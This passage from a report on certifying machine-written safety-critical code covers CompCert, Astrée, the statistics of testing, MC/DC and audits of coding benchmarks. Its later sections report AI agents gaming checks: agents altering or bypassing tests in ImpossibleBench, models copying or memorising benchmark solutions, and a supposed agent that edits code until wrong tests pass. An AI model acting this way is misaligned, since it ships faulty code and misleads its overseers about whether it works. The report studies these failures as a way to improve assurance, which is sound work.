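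One published function reports whether a memory transfer has finished. Its contract requires it to read a hardware status register exactly once, then return "busy" if the busy bit is set, "error" if only the error bit is set, and "OK" otherwise. The two bits' positions come from the hardware's data sheet. A proof cannot catch a position copied wrongly into the design, just as it cannot catch a mistaken limit of 30 that appears in both code and contract, so Airbus relies on people reading the design.

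### Astrée and run-time errors

Astrée, a static analyser based on abstract interpretation, checks a narrower property. It is designed to prove that a C program has no run-time errors, such as division by zero, arithmetic overflow or an array index out of bounds. Nobody has to write a contract, because the C standard and the project's coding rules already define these errors. But the faulty limiter, which lets 28 degrees through, contains no run-time error, so Astrée would accept it.

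False alarms are the practical obstacle, and Souyris and Delmas say in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that engineers have to reduce them to zero for both safety and industrial reasons. Astrée's developers therefore specialised it for control software generated from diagrams. According to Souyris and colleagues, it raised almost no false alarms on such software and could analyse 500,000 lines in an acceptable time.

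Astrée received certification credit later than Caveat did. In 2009 Airbus had qualified Caveat and two tools that compute upper bounds on execution time and stack use, but was still validating Astrée for future projects. In the 2018 process, analysers of this kind automate the reviews of source code for accuracy and consistency. Astrée also supports the unit proofs, which assume that arithmetic never overflows and that pointers are valid. Without that support, a correct proof of a function might not apply to the program.

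### CompCert in nuclear plants and aircraft

Researchers at the French institute Inria led the work on CompCert, the verified compiler for C. Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018) state its theorem in *CompCert*: if the compiler produces code without reporting an error, the compiled program's observable behaviour is one the source program allows. Observable behaviour means whether the program stops and every input and output action it performs. The one exception is where the C standard leaves behaviour undefined, as with an array index out of bounds, in which case the compiled program may do anything.

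CompCert compiles code in 20 passes through 11 intermediate languages. Its developers proved each pass correct separately in the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq) and then combined the proofs. This took about 100,000 lines of Coq and six person-years.

The German engine maker MTU used CompCert for the controller of diesel engines that drive emergency generators at nuclear power plants. If the grid fails, those generators power the systems that control and cool the reactor core. MTU needed evidence for every step from C source to executable, and the CompCert theorem covers only the middle of that path:

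| Step | Tool | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding macros and included files | GCC | A test suite fitted to MTU's coding rules |
| Ruling out undefined behaviour | Astrée | Sound static analysis |
| Translating C to assembly | CompCert | The proof, plus a public validation suite for the unproved parts of parsing |
| Assembling and linking | GCC | Valex, a tool that compares the executable with CompCert's assembly code |

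MTU also tested the software extensively in a simulator and then on a real engine to validate every aspect of the functional system requirements. AbsInt's *Formally verified compilation* dates the qualification to 2017, under the strictest category of the nuclear standard IEC 60880. AbsInt sells both CompCert and Astrée, and several of its staff wrote the paper with MTU's engineers. Aside from certification, they report that CompCert let MTU turn on compiler optimisation, which cut the estimated worst-case processor load by about 28 percent. MTU had switched off all optimisation in its previous compiler to reduce risk.

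Qualifying CompCert took longer in aviation. Airbus engineers and Inria researchers evaluated it for level A software in *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software* (Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues, 2012). In March 2026 the CompCert project announced that the compiler had been qualified for a computer on the ATR 42 and 72 regional aircraft, and that this was the first time using a compiler could earn credit under DO-178C, DO-333 and DO-330. AbsInt, the vendor, says in *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) that proofs about source code can now replace certain tests of object code against the low-level requirements. It lists transient hardware faults and incorrect interrupt handling among the things that DO-333 still leaves to testing. CompCert had a published proof and Airbus's backing, which a coding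 agent lacks, and qualification still came fourteen years after the evaluation.

### An untrusted producer and a trusted checker

For some of the algorithms in CompCert, the developers proved correct only the program that checks the answer, not the code that produces it. Computer scientists call this translation validation when the answer is a translated program. *Validating Register Allocation and Spilling* (Rideau and Leroy, 2010) traces the idea to a 1975 doctoral thesis. Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, applies the idea to software from unknown producers. The producer ships a program with a proof that it obeys the recipient's safety rules, and the recipient checks the proof against the program before running it, without needing to know who wrote either one.

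Rideau and Leroy's example is register allocation. A program may use any number of variables, but a processor has only a few registers, the fast storage cells in which it does arithmetic. The compiler must decide which register holds which variable at each moment. Good allocators are complicated, and a mistake can overwrite a value that the program still needs.

Suppose that a flight computer predicts the pilot's next command r from the current command a and the previous one p, by adding the latest change to the current command:

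```
d = a - p
r = a + d
return r
```

By convention, a arrives in register R1, p arrives in R2, and the result leaves in R1. The untrusted allocator proposes this:

```
R2 = R1 - R2
R1 = R1 + R2
return R1
```

The validator first confirms that the two programs perform the same operations in the same order. (The allocator may insert instructions that only copy values, and may delete some that have no effect.) Then it works backwards from the end and keeps a list of equations that must hold for the two programs to agree:

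1. At the return, r must equal R1.
2. The addition computes r and R1. They will be equal if the inputs were equal, so the validator replaces the equation with two others: a = R1 and d = R2.
3. The subtraction computes d and R2. It doesn't disturb a or R1, so a = R1 can stay. The validator replaces d = R2 with equations for the inputs, a = R1 and p = R2.
4. At the start, the list is a = R1 and p = R2. This is exactly what the convention guarantees, so the validator accepts.

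Now suppose that the allocator has a bug and puts d in R1 as well:

```
R1 = R1 - R2
R1 = R1 + R1
return R1
```

If the current command is 10 degrees and the previous one was 8, the right answer is 12, but this program returns 4. The validator works backwards and requires both a = R1 and d = R1 before the addition. But the subtraction overwrites R1 while a keeps its old value, so a = R1 is not guaranteed afterwards. The validator rejects the program, and the compiler stops with an error.

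Rideau and Leroy proved in Coq that whenever the validator accepts, the two programs behave identically. This guarantee holds regardless of how the allocator works or whether an expert, a student or a language model wrote it. The validator is 350 lines long and its proof is 900, whereas a complete proof of CompCert's earlier allocation method needed more than 10,000. On CompCert's test suite, the validator raised no false alarms and caught several mistakes in Rideau and Leroy's own allocator. It added about 6 percent to compilation time. Nobody has proved the validator complete, so it might reject a correct allocation. CompCert has used an allocator checked in this way since version 2.0 in 2013.

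Framatome, which supplies reactor protection systems, applies the same design one step earlier. Its engineers draw diagrams of connected function blocks, and a generator turns the diagrams into C. Kreckel and Bérard (2026), in *Certified Translation in TXS Core*, describe a separate program that checks the generated C against the diagram. It verifies that both contain the same blocks and signals, and that the code runs the source of each signal before its destination. CompCert then compiles the C. Framatome has no machine-checked proof of the checker. It relies instead on diversity, using a different programming language for the checker than for the generator so that the two would not share a fault. Kreckel and Bérard add that the finished system still needs comprehensive validation.

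### Where the bugs were

The best evidence on compilers comes from Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs with only one meaning under the C standard. If the same program gives different results when built with two compilers, at least one compiler is wrong. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe three years of this testing, during which they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

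Yang and colleagues found wrong-code bugs in CompCert, but these lay outside its proof. After the developers fixed them, about six CPU-years of further testing found no more, and Yang and colleagues wrote of CompCert's "apparent unbreakability". They found bugs in the optimising middle stages of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's, which the proof covers.

Random tests are weaker evidence than six CPU-years of testing may suggest. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) point out that after Csmith had stopped finding bugs in GCC and LLVM, other methods found plenty. A generator stops finding bugs because of its own biases, and the compiler may still have many. Regehr, a co-author of both studies, ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and another million through version 2.1 without finding a miscompilation. But GCC miscompiled only one program in the first run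 and none in the second. Regehr has since tested a C compiler written by the AI model Claude. After 11 bug fixes, it miscompiled none of about 200,000 programs from each of two generators. A clean record on random programs therefore no longer distinguishes a proved compiler, even from a machine-written one, but the proof also covers all the programs that no generator has tried.

Bugs still turn up in CompCert's trusted base. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, acknowledge that some past bugs could have produced incorrect code without warning. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) gives recent examples. When printing assembly code, CompCert put the parts of one rarely used instruction in the wrong order. The formal model of two other instructions omitted that they overwrite temporary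 registers, so a valid proof about the model did not hold for the processor. Users can reduce some of this risk, as Framatome does by avoiding every CompCert extension that lacks a proof, according to *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026).

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, reviewed and tested three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients. Eleven were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects the proved part to the operating system and the network, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the distributed protocols that the proofs covered.

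The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof that its C code meets its specification, publish a list of what the proof assumes. The list includes:

- the hardware works as the model describes and nobody has tampered with it
- the hand-written assembly code is correct
- the code that starts the kernel is correct
- the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly
- devices that can write directly to memory are either switched off or trusted

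A certification applicant could turn each line into a test or a review. Most of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found came from false assumptions that sound proofs relied on, which suggests that the effort should go into these checks.

### Does the precedent extend to language models?

These projects differ from a coding agent's work in at least three ways, and the differences don't all matter equally.

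Experts wrote the specifications in these projects. At Airbus, engineers write the contracts and colleagues read them. CompCert's specification is the meaning of C and of assembly language, which many people have studied for years. The limiter is no different in this respect if an engineer writes its contract and the model writes only the code. If the model also writes the contract, these projects offer no supporting precedent, because none of them let the untrusted producer decide what counted as correct. Register allocation is also an unusually favourable case because the original program completely specifies the new one, whereas the limiter starts as a sentence in English. Translation validation therefore suits a model that optimises or translates existing code better than one that writes new code.

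The proof tools were stable, or at least changes to them were controlled. Airbus's process manager reruns a tool's qualification tests whenever a project uses the tool with new options or on a new machine. The need for stable tools hardly weakens the precedent, since a team can freeze the version of its prover no matter who writes the code.

None of these producers was optimised against its checker. The bugs in Rideau and Leroy's allocator were accidents, whereas a model trained on a checker's verdicts may come to favour whatever the checker lets through. Their theorem would still apply to such a model, because it holds for every output an allocator could produce, including one designed to deceive the validator. The empirical evidence would be weaker. Csmith generates programs at random and Airbus qualified Caveat on representative cases, so neither shows how often a producer would hit a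 gap like the two badly modelled instructions if it were rewarded for doing so. Framatome's checker would also need a new argument, because using a different programming language protects against accidental errors shared with the producer, but not against a producer that searches for weaknesses.

Some engineers already combine AI agents with provers. Ochem (2026) describes one case in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*. This is a vendor's account, since Ochem is chief product officer of AdaCore, which sells tools for SPARK. Seven years earlier, he had proved a set of memory operations in SPARK. The proof failed with the latest prover, although he still thought the code was correct. He estimated that the repair would take several days. An AI agent, given a few high-level hints, did it in about an hour by changing the code and rerunning the prover until every check passed. He then had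 the agent reduce the prover's time limit from 600 seconds to 120.

This was close to the best case for an agent because the specifications already existed, as did many of the intermediate assertions that explain why the code is correct. Ochem does not claim certification credit, but still lists checks on the compiler's output, the running program and the prover itself. Adding assertions is safe because the prover has to prove each one, but it is unsafe to weaken a contract or use SPARK's Assume statement, which the prover takes as true without proof. Ochem links to the agent's changes but does not describe a check for either problem. A certified project would need one, which could simply lock the contracts and reject any change that adds an assumption.

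## What passing tests can show about failure rates and correctness

Aviation authorities want a failure that could destroy an airliner, such as an elevator command that overloads the tail, to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure. Each aircraft also has many critical systems, which raises the overall risk. Tests can't confirm a rate this low in any practical amount of time.

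### How long the test would have to run

Suppose that the software fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without a failure is then e^(−λn). To claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no worse than 10^-9 per hour, the testers need a run so long that software with exactly that rate would have only a 5 percent chance of surviving it:

e^(−n × 10^-9) = 0.05

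n = −ln(0.05) / 10^-9 ≈ 3 × 10^9 hours

Three billion hours is about 340,000 years. To reach that total, a thousand flight computers would have to run in parallel for about 340 years without a single failure.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) used a stricter target, a failure probability of 10^-9 for a whole ten-hour mission. They calculated that such a system would take about 10^10 hours on average to fail once, which is 1.14 million years on one machine or 114 years on 10,000 machines.

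Littlewood and Strigini asked how confident an observer should be in software after a test without failures. If the observer starts with no opinion about the software and sees it run for T hours without failing, the probability that it survives another t hours is T/(T + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the probability of surviving the next 1,000 is therefore only 50 percent. To raise that probability to 95 percent, the observer would need to see 19,000 hours without failure.

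Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve this problem. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and each later one takes longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the faults found in six experimental programs and extrapolated it to the required failure rate. They estimated that the last fault testers would have to remove would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear, depending on the program. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to gain confidence in the repair seems to be another long run without failures.

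Both papers assume that the test inputs resemble those the software will receive in service. The limiter with 30 typed instead of 25 fails only when the command is between 25 and 30 degrees. If such a command occurs once in a million flight hours, the failure rate is 10^-6 per hour, but in an aerobatic aircraft the same code might fail on every flight. A tester who picks −40, −10, 0, 10 and 40 by hand has not sampled them from any aircraft's operation, so the five passes are not evidence for any particular failure rate.

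### Faster tests and more versions

A computer can test the limiter faster than real time. At ten commands per second, three billion hours is about 10^14 commands, which a machine checking a billion commands per second would finish in about 30 hours. Butler and Finelli accept that accelerated testing can work for a system that receives inputs rarely and can process them quickly. For a system with one input per month, they calculated an expected test time of 16 days. But a whole flight-control program receives ten or more inputs per second and usually needs much of the time between inputs to process them.

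Somebody or something also has to judge each output, and Butler and Finelli note that this often takes longer than running the program. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini agree that cheap computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the test harness and the oracle are trustworthy. For example, if the limiter's oracle also contains the value 30, all 10^14 commands pass.

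Having separate teams write three versions of the program and letting the versions vote doesn't avoid the need for a long test either, unless their failures can be assumed independent. If each version fails on one input in a million, independence would mean that two or more fail together on only about three inputs in 10^12. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, cited by Butler and Finelli, 27 versions of one program were run on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard for everyone, and programmers may misread a specification in the same way. There is even less reason to assume independence for three versions written by one language model. Testers could measure the rate of joint failures directly, but that requires the same impossibly long test.

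### What the standards claim about failure rates

Software standards do not claim to measure very low failure rates. According to Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, the civil aviation target of 10^-9 excluded software faults. DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed", according to a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. IEC 61508, the industrial standard, recommends probabilistic testing but acknowledges that very low failure rates are hard to demonstrate that way.

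A level A approval therefore records that the applicant met a demanding list of objectives. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini summarised their 1993 complaint about DO-178B, which was that the standard required a very low failure probability and, since nobody could prove it, accepted an insufficient method instead. Some readers had called this a caricature. Littlewood and Strigini also report that other people cite the same arithmetic to defend the standard, because demanding a demonstration that nobody can give would be pointless.

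No deaths since 1992 have been attributed to badly implemented requirements, which suggests that the objectives help but doesn't explain how. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) observe in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* that most of the work is examining documents and code, whereas a failure rate concerns software as it runs. The value of the work doesn't come from finding faults either, because a fault found so late would cast serious doubt on the whole development process.

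### The probability that a program has no faults

Their answer is that reviews, analyses and proofs raise confidence that the program has no dangerous faults at all. Let p be the probability that this is true, and let q be the probability that a faulty program fails on any one flight. The probability of n flights without a failure is then

p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n

The second term shrinks as the number of flights grows, but the first does not, so the probability of never seeing a failure is at least p however long the fleet flies.

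*Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) illustrates the benefit with a simple example. Suppose a protection system will face 10,000 independent demands over its lifetime, and its owner wants to be 90 percent sure that it never fails. One way is to show that it fails on no more than one demand in 100,000. By the calculation above, that takes about 300,000 test demands without a failure for 95 percent confidence. The other way is to justify a 90 percent probability that the system has no faults. If the planned lifetime doubles, the first approach needs twice as many tests, while the second needs no further evidence.

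A proof could support a numerical claim here because it can be strong evidence that the limiter isn't faulty, although it doesn't show how often a faulty limiter would fail.

Even when software is probably fault-free, passengers would want some protection in case it is faulty. Strigini and Povyakalo consider avionics software with a 90 percent chance of being fault-free and, if it is faulty, a 1 percent chance of failing on each flight. That risk would be unacceptable. Test flights would very probably reveal such a fault, since software with a 1 percent failure rate would survive 1,000 flights only about once in 23,000 attempts. But test flights can't rule out much rarer failures, because there are too few of them. Rushby and colleagues estimate that a successful aircraft type makes perhaps 1,000 flights before certification and 10^8 to 10^9 over its life.

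They suggest that certification works in stages. The evidence at approval only has to justify the first six months or so of operation with a small fleet. If those months pass without a failure, the record helps to justify the next six months with a larger fleet, and the process repeats. In 2014 this was a theory they proposed to test with certifiers. It also depends on the software staying the same, so an agent that rewrites the code every few weeks would repeatedly invalidate the record.

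A high probability of being fault-free is more plausible for a simple program, and it may matter most when that program backs up a complicated one. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, analyse systems in which either of two channels can bring about a safe state. In their example, the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, the main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code and a required failure probability of no more than 10^-3 per demand, while the backup is simple and hard-wired. They prove that it is safe to multiply the probability that the complicated channel fails by the probability that the simple one has any fault. It is not safe to multiply the failure probabilities of two ordinary channels, because the same demand may make both fail. If the main system met its requirement and the backup had a 1 percent probability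 of containing a fault, the whole system would fail on at most one demand in 100,000.

The proof assumes the two numbers are known. In practice, an assessor estimates both, and the estimates may be wrong for the same reason. For example, an assessor who misunderstands the hazard may be too optimistic about both channels.

The main objection is that p is very hard to justify. An assessor could point to earlier products of the same process, but even if they have run for years without a failure, nobody can be certain that they had no faults, or that the new product resembles them closely enough. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded n times out of n, and we started with no opinion about it, the probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten perfect projects give about 92 percent. A language model released last month may have no such projects, and it isn't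 clear how far the previous model's record applies to it.

Proofs should do better than this, but nobody knows by how much. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. The 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems are useful evidence, but three systems are far too few to give a rate. A proof alone also cannot show that a channel is "perfect" in Littlewood and Rushby's sense, which means that it never suffers a critical failure, whether or not it meets its written specification. How much the limiter's proof raises p therefore depends on how sure we are that the verifier, the specification, the model of the machine and the requirement itself are all correct. If, for illustration, we are 99 percent sure of each, given that the earlier ones are correct, the probability that all four are correct is about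 96 percent, and a better prover can increase only our confidence in the verifier.

### MC/DC and the value of coverage

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is the coverage criterion for level A software. A decision is an expression that determines which branch the program takes, and its conditions are the true-or-false parts it contains. MC/DC requires every condition and every decision to be both true and false at some point during testing, and the tests must show that each condition can change the decision's outcome on its own.

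Suppose that the elevator should follow the autopilot only if the autopilot is engaged and at least one of two sensors, A and B, is valid. This decision has three conditions and eight possible combinations. Four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | Engaged | A valid | B valid | Follow the autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
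| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the autopilot is engaged, and the outcome changes. The outcome also changes between tests 1 and 3, which differ only in sensor A, and between tests 3 and 4, which differ only in sensor B.

A weaker criterion, decision coverage, requires only that the whole decision be true in at least one test and false in at least one other. A tester could satisfy it with one test in which all three conditions are true and another in which all are false. If the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or" between the sensors, both tests would still pass. Test 1 in the table catches that mistake, because the faulty code does not follow the autopilot when only sensor A is valid.

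But suppose the programmer wrote "exactly one sensor is valid" instead of "at least one". The wrong code would pass all four tests, and the tests would still achieve full MC/DC. In flight, the elevator would not respond to the autopilot whenever both sensors worked, which is nearly always. A tester who works from the requirement, as DO-178C specifies, would probably include that case. The original five tests of the faulty limiter also achieve full MC/DC, because each of the limiter's decisions has only one condition.

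These examples fit Inozemtseva and Holmes's finding that coverage has no strong correlation with a test suite's effectiveness once suite size is held constant. The finding suggests that suites with high coverage find more faults partly because they contain more tests. Engineers usually raise coverage by adding tests, so holding the number constant removes some of the benefit that a coverage target brings in practice. That is a good reason to keep the target, but a coverage figure is still not an estimate of how many faults remain. Sion and April consider it a stronger criterion to plant faults in a program and count how many the tests detect, and they cite evidence that detecting planted faults correlates with finding real ones.

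### Audits of the tests that judge coding models

People rarely recheck a large collection of test suites one by one. Benchmarks for coding models are an exception, because developers need to know whether a low score is due to the model or the tests.

SWE-bench takes its problems from real repairs to 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the repair, and its changes must pass tests that it cannot see. Some tests check the repair, and others check that nothing else has broken. In 2024, OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of the problems, with three experts per problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

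OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports what happened when engineers looked again. They audited 138 of the 500 problems, which OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4 percent, or 82 problems:

- In 35.5 percent, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One suite imported a function called get_annotation, a name that the description never mentioned, so solutions that called it anything else failed.
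- In 18.8 percent, the tests checked behaviour that the description didn't ask for. One set of tests covered three separate defects, though the description mentioned only one.
- The remaining 5.1 percent had other flaws.

Most of these are false rejects, since the tests fail programs that do what the description asks. The audit was unlikely to find false accepts because it selected problems that a model often failed. A suite that accepts wrong programs produces passes, which nobody had reason to examine. Because of this selection, the 59.4 percent does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 problems are about 16 percent of the 500, and that is a minimum because nobody audited the other 362. That is still high for a benchmark in which three experts had already approved each problem.

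OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one of them, its reasoning referred to a parameter it had memorized from the project's later releases. The code may well be correct, but the pass is weak evidence of how the model would do on a problem it had never seen.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final judgment, which put the number of broken tasks at 200 (27.4 percent of the 731). Five engineers per task reviewed the same 286 and put the number at 249 (34.1 percent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of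 the tasks were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes one individual's audit of the full set, which found 15 to 24 percent of tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

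This audit did count test suites that allow false accepts. OpenAI calls them low-coverage tests because they check too little of the requested feature to catch every incomplete repair. The agents listed low coverage as the main problem in 4.1 percent of the benchmark's tasks and the engineers in 9.4 percent, the largest difference between the two reviews. The engineers may have been too strict, but if they were right, the automated review missed more than half of these flaws, which matter most for safety. The true share could also be higher, since nobody reviewed the tasks that the filter let through.

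For certification, accepting wrong programs is a much more serious error than rejecting correct ones. In the earlier example, about 0.23 percent of accepted programs were wrong. If strict tests cut the acceptance of correct programs from 95 to 70 percent, that figure rises only to 0.32 percent. If weak tests instead raise the acceptance of wrong programs from 2 to 10 percent, it rises to 1.2 percent, about five times the original.

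The audit percentages don't apply to avionics. Volunteers wrote most of the benchmark tests, each to check one particular repair, and they could discuss anything unclear with their colleagues. Under DO-178C, engineers derive the tests from reviewed requirements, and other engineers review the tests. But that process also relies on experts noticing a bad test when they read it, and three experts per problem did not catch all the bad tests in SWE-bench Verified.

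Tests for other kinds of machine-written code can be even weaker. *More with Less* (Shen, Xu and Zhang, 2026) uses language models to translate scientific programs between systems for parallel computing. Its automated check accepts a translation if it runs to the end, reports no error code and doesn't print the word "FAIL". A program can pass this check and still compute the wrong numbers. A separate audit by a language model found wrong translations that both the compiler and the output check had accepted.

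### Visible and hidden tests

One way to estimate false accepts is to run a second, more thorough set of tests on programs that have passed the first. EvalPlus does this for two older benchmarks of short Python functions, HumanEval and MBPP. Sion and April report that the additional tests substantially lowered the measured share of correct programs, so many of the earlier passes were false accepts. Newer models do better on such small tasks. In a pilot, the agent Sion and April used solved 19 of 20 EvalPlus problems, which left too few faults to study. The limiter is a similarly short function, and a model today would probably get it right if the specification were right.

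Passing tests is weaker evidence of correctness for larger programs. SpecBench, by Zhao and colleagues, gives agents a written specification and a visible set of tests, then checks the result with hidden tests that combine several features. Sion and April define the gap as the share of programs that pass the visible tests minus the share that pass the hidden ones. If 95 percent passed the visible tests and 70 percent passed the hidden ones, the gap would be 25 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues found that leading agents pass nearly all the visible tests on systems-level tasks but still fail hidden ones, and that the gap grows with the size of the code. Most certified systems are large, so this finding is more relevant to them than a good score on short functions.

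A gap of zero would not prove the programs correct, because the hidden tests are also only a sample and come from the same specification as the visible ones.

The tests in ImpossibleBench, by Zhong and colleagues, contradict the specifications, so a program that follows its specification must fail and every pass is known to be a false accept. An agent that always put the specification first would score zero, but Zhong and colleagues found that agents often changed the tests or got around them.

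The contradictions in ImpossibleBench are deliberate, but the audits of SWE-bench show that tests and descriptions also disagree by accident. Suppose the limiter's specification gives the limit as 25 degrees, while one test expects a command of 28 to come back as 28. A careful engineer would stop and ask which is right, but an agent that keeps working until every test passes would change the 25 in its code to 30 and deliver a faulty limiter with no failing tests.

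## Machine-written proofs of weak specifications

When a proof replaces tests, much of the burden of assurance moves to the contract. Rozier described specification as arguably the biggest bottleneck for formal methods in autonomous systems (*Specification*, 2016). Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan also say the key challenge is turning ambiguous English requirements into formal ones (*Leveraging LLMs for Formal Software Requirements*). A language model can now write a contract in seconds, along with the program and the proof, so the hard part is finding out whether the contract is any good.

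### Acceptance, reference and fidelity

Studies of machine-written proofs often report a single number, the share of programs that the verifier accepted. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, replace it with three measures and apply each one to the programs that passed the one before:

1. Acceptance: the verifier accepts the program.
2. Reference: at least one proved postcondition refers to the separate specification.
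3. Fidelity: the specification captures the requirement.

Their example is a function that returns the largest number in a list. In Dafny, a specification file could define the right answer like this:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, r: int) {
  r in nums && forall x :: x in nums ==> x <= r
}
```

MaxCorrect is true if r is in the list and no number in the list is larger. Now suppose that the implementation file contains this method:

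```
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (r: int) {
  r := 0;
}
```

Dafny accepts the program after checking only that the method finishes and has no run-time errors. The method has no postcondition, which in Dafny would begin with the word "ensures", so nothing connects it to MaxCorrect. The program passes on acceptance and fails on reference.

If someone adds the line "ensures MaxCorrect(nums, r)", Dafny rejects the method, because 0 is not the largest number in the list 5, 3, 7. But the method verifies again if the specification is weaker:

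```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, r: int) {
  r >= 0
}
```

This version passes on acceptance and reference but fails on fidelity, much like the limiter that always returns zero. The predicate also rules out some correct results, such as −3 as the largest number in the list −3, −5. Dafny would therefore accept the method that always returns zero and reject a correct one.

A simple program can check the second measure. It collects the names of all predicates and functions in the specification file, and accepts a method if at least one of its postconditions mentions one of those names. The check takes less than 10 milliseconds and proves nothing about what the predicates mean, so a named predicate that is always true passes. The check can also reject good contracts. If an engineer wrote the limiter's three-case specification directly into the method's postconditions, it would fail because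 it mentions none of the collected names, even though it determines the result for every command. Vempaty and colleagues warn that a missing reference does not prove that a contract is empty.

### A pipeline with 99.1 percent acceptance

The first experiment reproduced a pipeline that Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula published in 2025. A model writes a program in Dafny and revises it when the verifier reports errors, and Dafny then translates the program into Python. Vempaty and colleagues ran the pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7 on three collections of short programming problems, with ten attempts at each problem:

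| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 164 | 228 | 1,055 |
| Attempts that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs that refer to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Accepted programs that failed tests | 6.5% | 34.6% | 38.4% |

The last row is calculated from their counts and excludes a few programs that did not compile or could not run in the test harness.

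On HumanEval, 94.7 percent of the accepted programs had no postcondition. The main reason is probably the prompt, which Vempaty and colleagues copied from the original pipeline. Its example contains a method with no postcondition, followed by "expect" statements, which are checked only when the program runs. During verification, Dafny assumes that they hold. A program whose Max method always returns zero could therefore pass verification, even with an "expect" statement that Max returns 7 for the list 5, 3, 7. The error would show up only when someone ran the program.

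Vempaty and colleagues blame the metric rather than the pipeline, because the prompt never asked for postconditions. They tested only one model and cannot separate the effect of the prompt from those of the model and the problems. The 1.9 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how well a model writes contracts when asked to. The 94.7 percent figure is more useful for judging what "verified" meant here, because a program with no postcondition guarantees its callers nothing about the result beyond its type. The warning about missing references applies only to the further 3.4 percent of programs that had a postcondition without a reference.

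The test results show that Dafny's acceptance was weak evidence that a program was correct. On LiveCodeBench, Dafny rejected 819 attempts and accepted 3,629 programs that then failed the tests. Even if all 819 rejected attempts were wrong, Dafny accepted about 82 percent of the wrong programs, so the false-accept rate f was at least about 0.82. Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure of the strength of evidence is then at most about 0.10, compared with 0.96 in the earlier example of a verifier that accepts 2 percent of wrong programs. On HumanEval, more thorough tests raise the share of accepted programs that fail from 6.5 to about 22 percent.

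Programs with postconditions did worse on the tests than programs without them, by 14 percentage points on HumanEval and by 6.5 and 9.4 points on the other two collections. The model may have written contracts mainly for harder problems, so this difference does not show that writing a contract harms the code. Vempaty and colleagues did not run the controlled comparison that would settle the question.

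An aviation applicant could not use the verifier's acceptance of these proofs as evidence that code meets its low-level requirements, because a proof of a method without a postcondition does not address any requirement on the method's result.

### Verified programs that fail hidden tests

For the second experiment, Vempaty and colleagues built their own pipeline, VCG. One agent divides each problem into components, and others write a specification, code and a proof for each component. A component counts as verified only if Dafny accepts it, at least one postcondition refers to the specification, and the code gives the right answers for the examples in the problem description. VCG produced 18,008 verified components across five benchmarks, all with at least one postcondition that refers to the specification, because the pipeline requires it.

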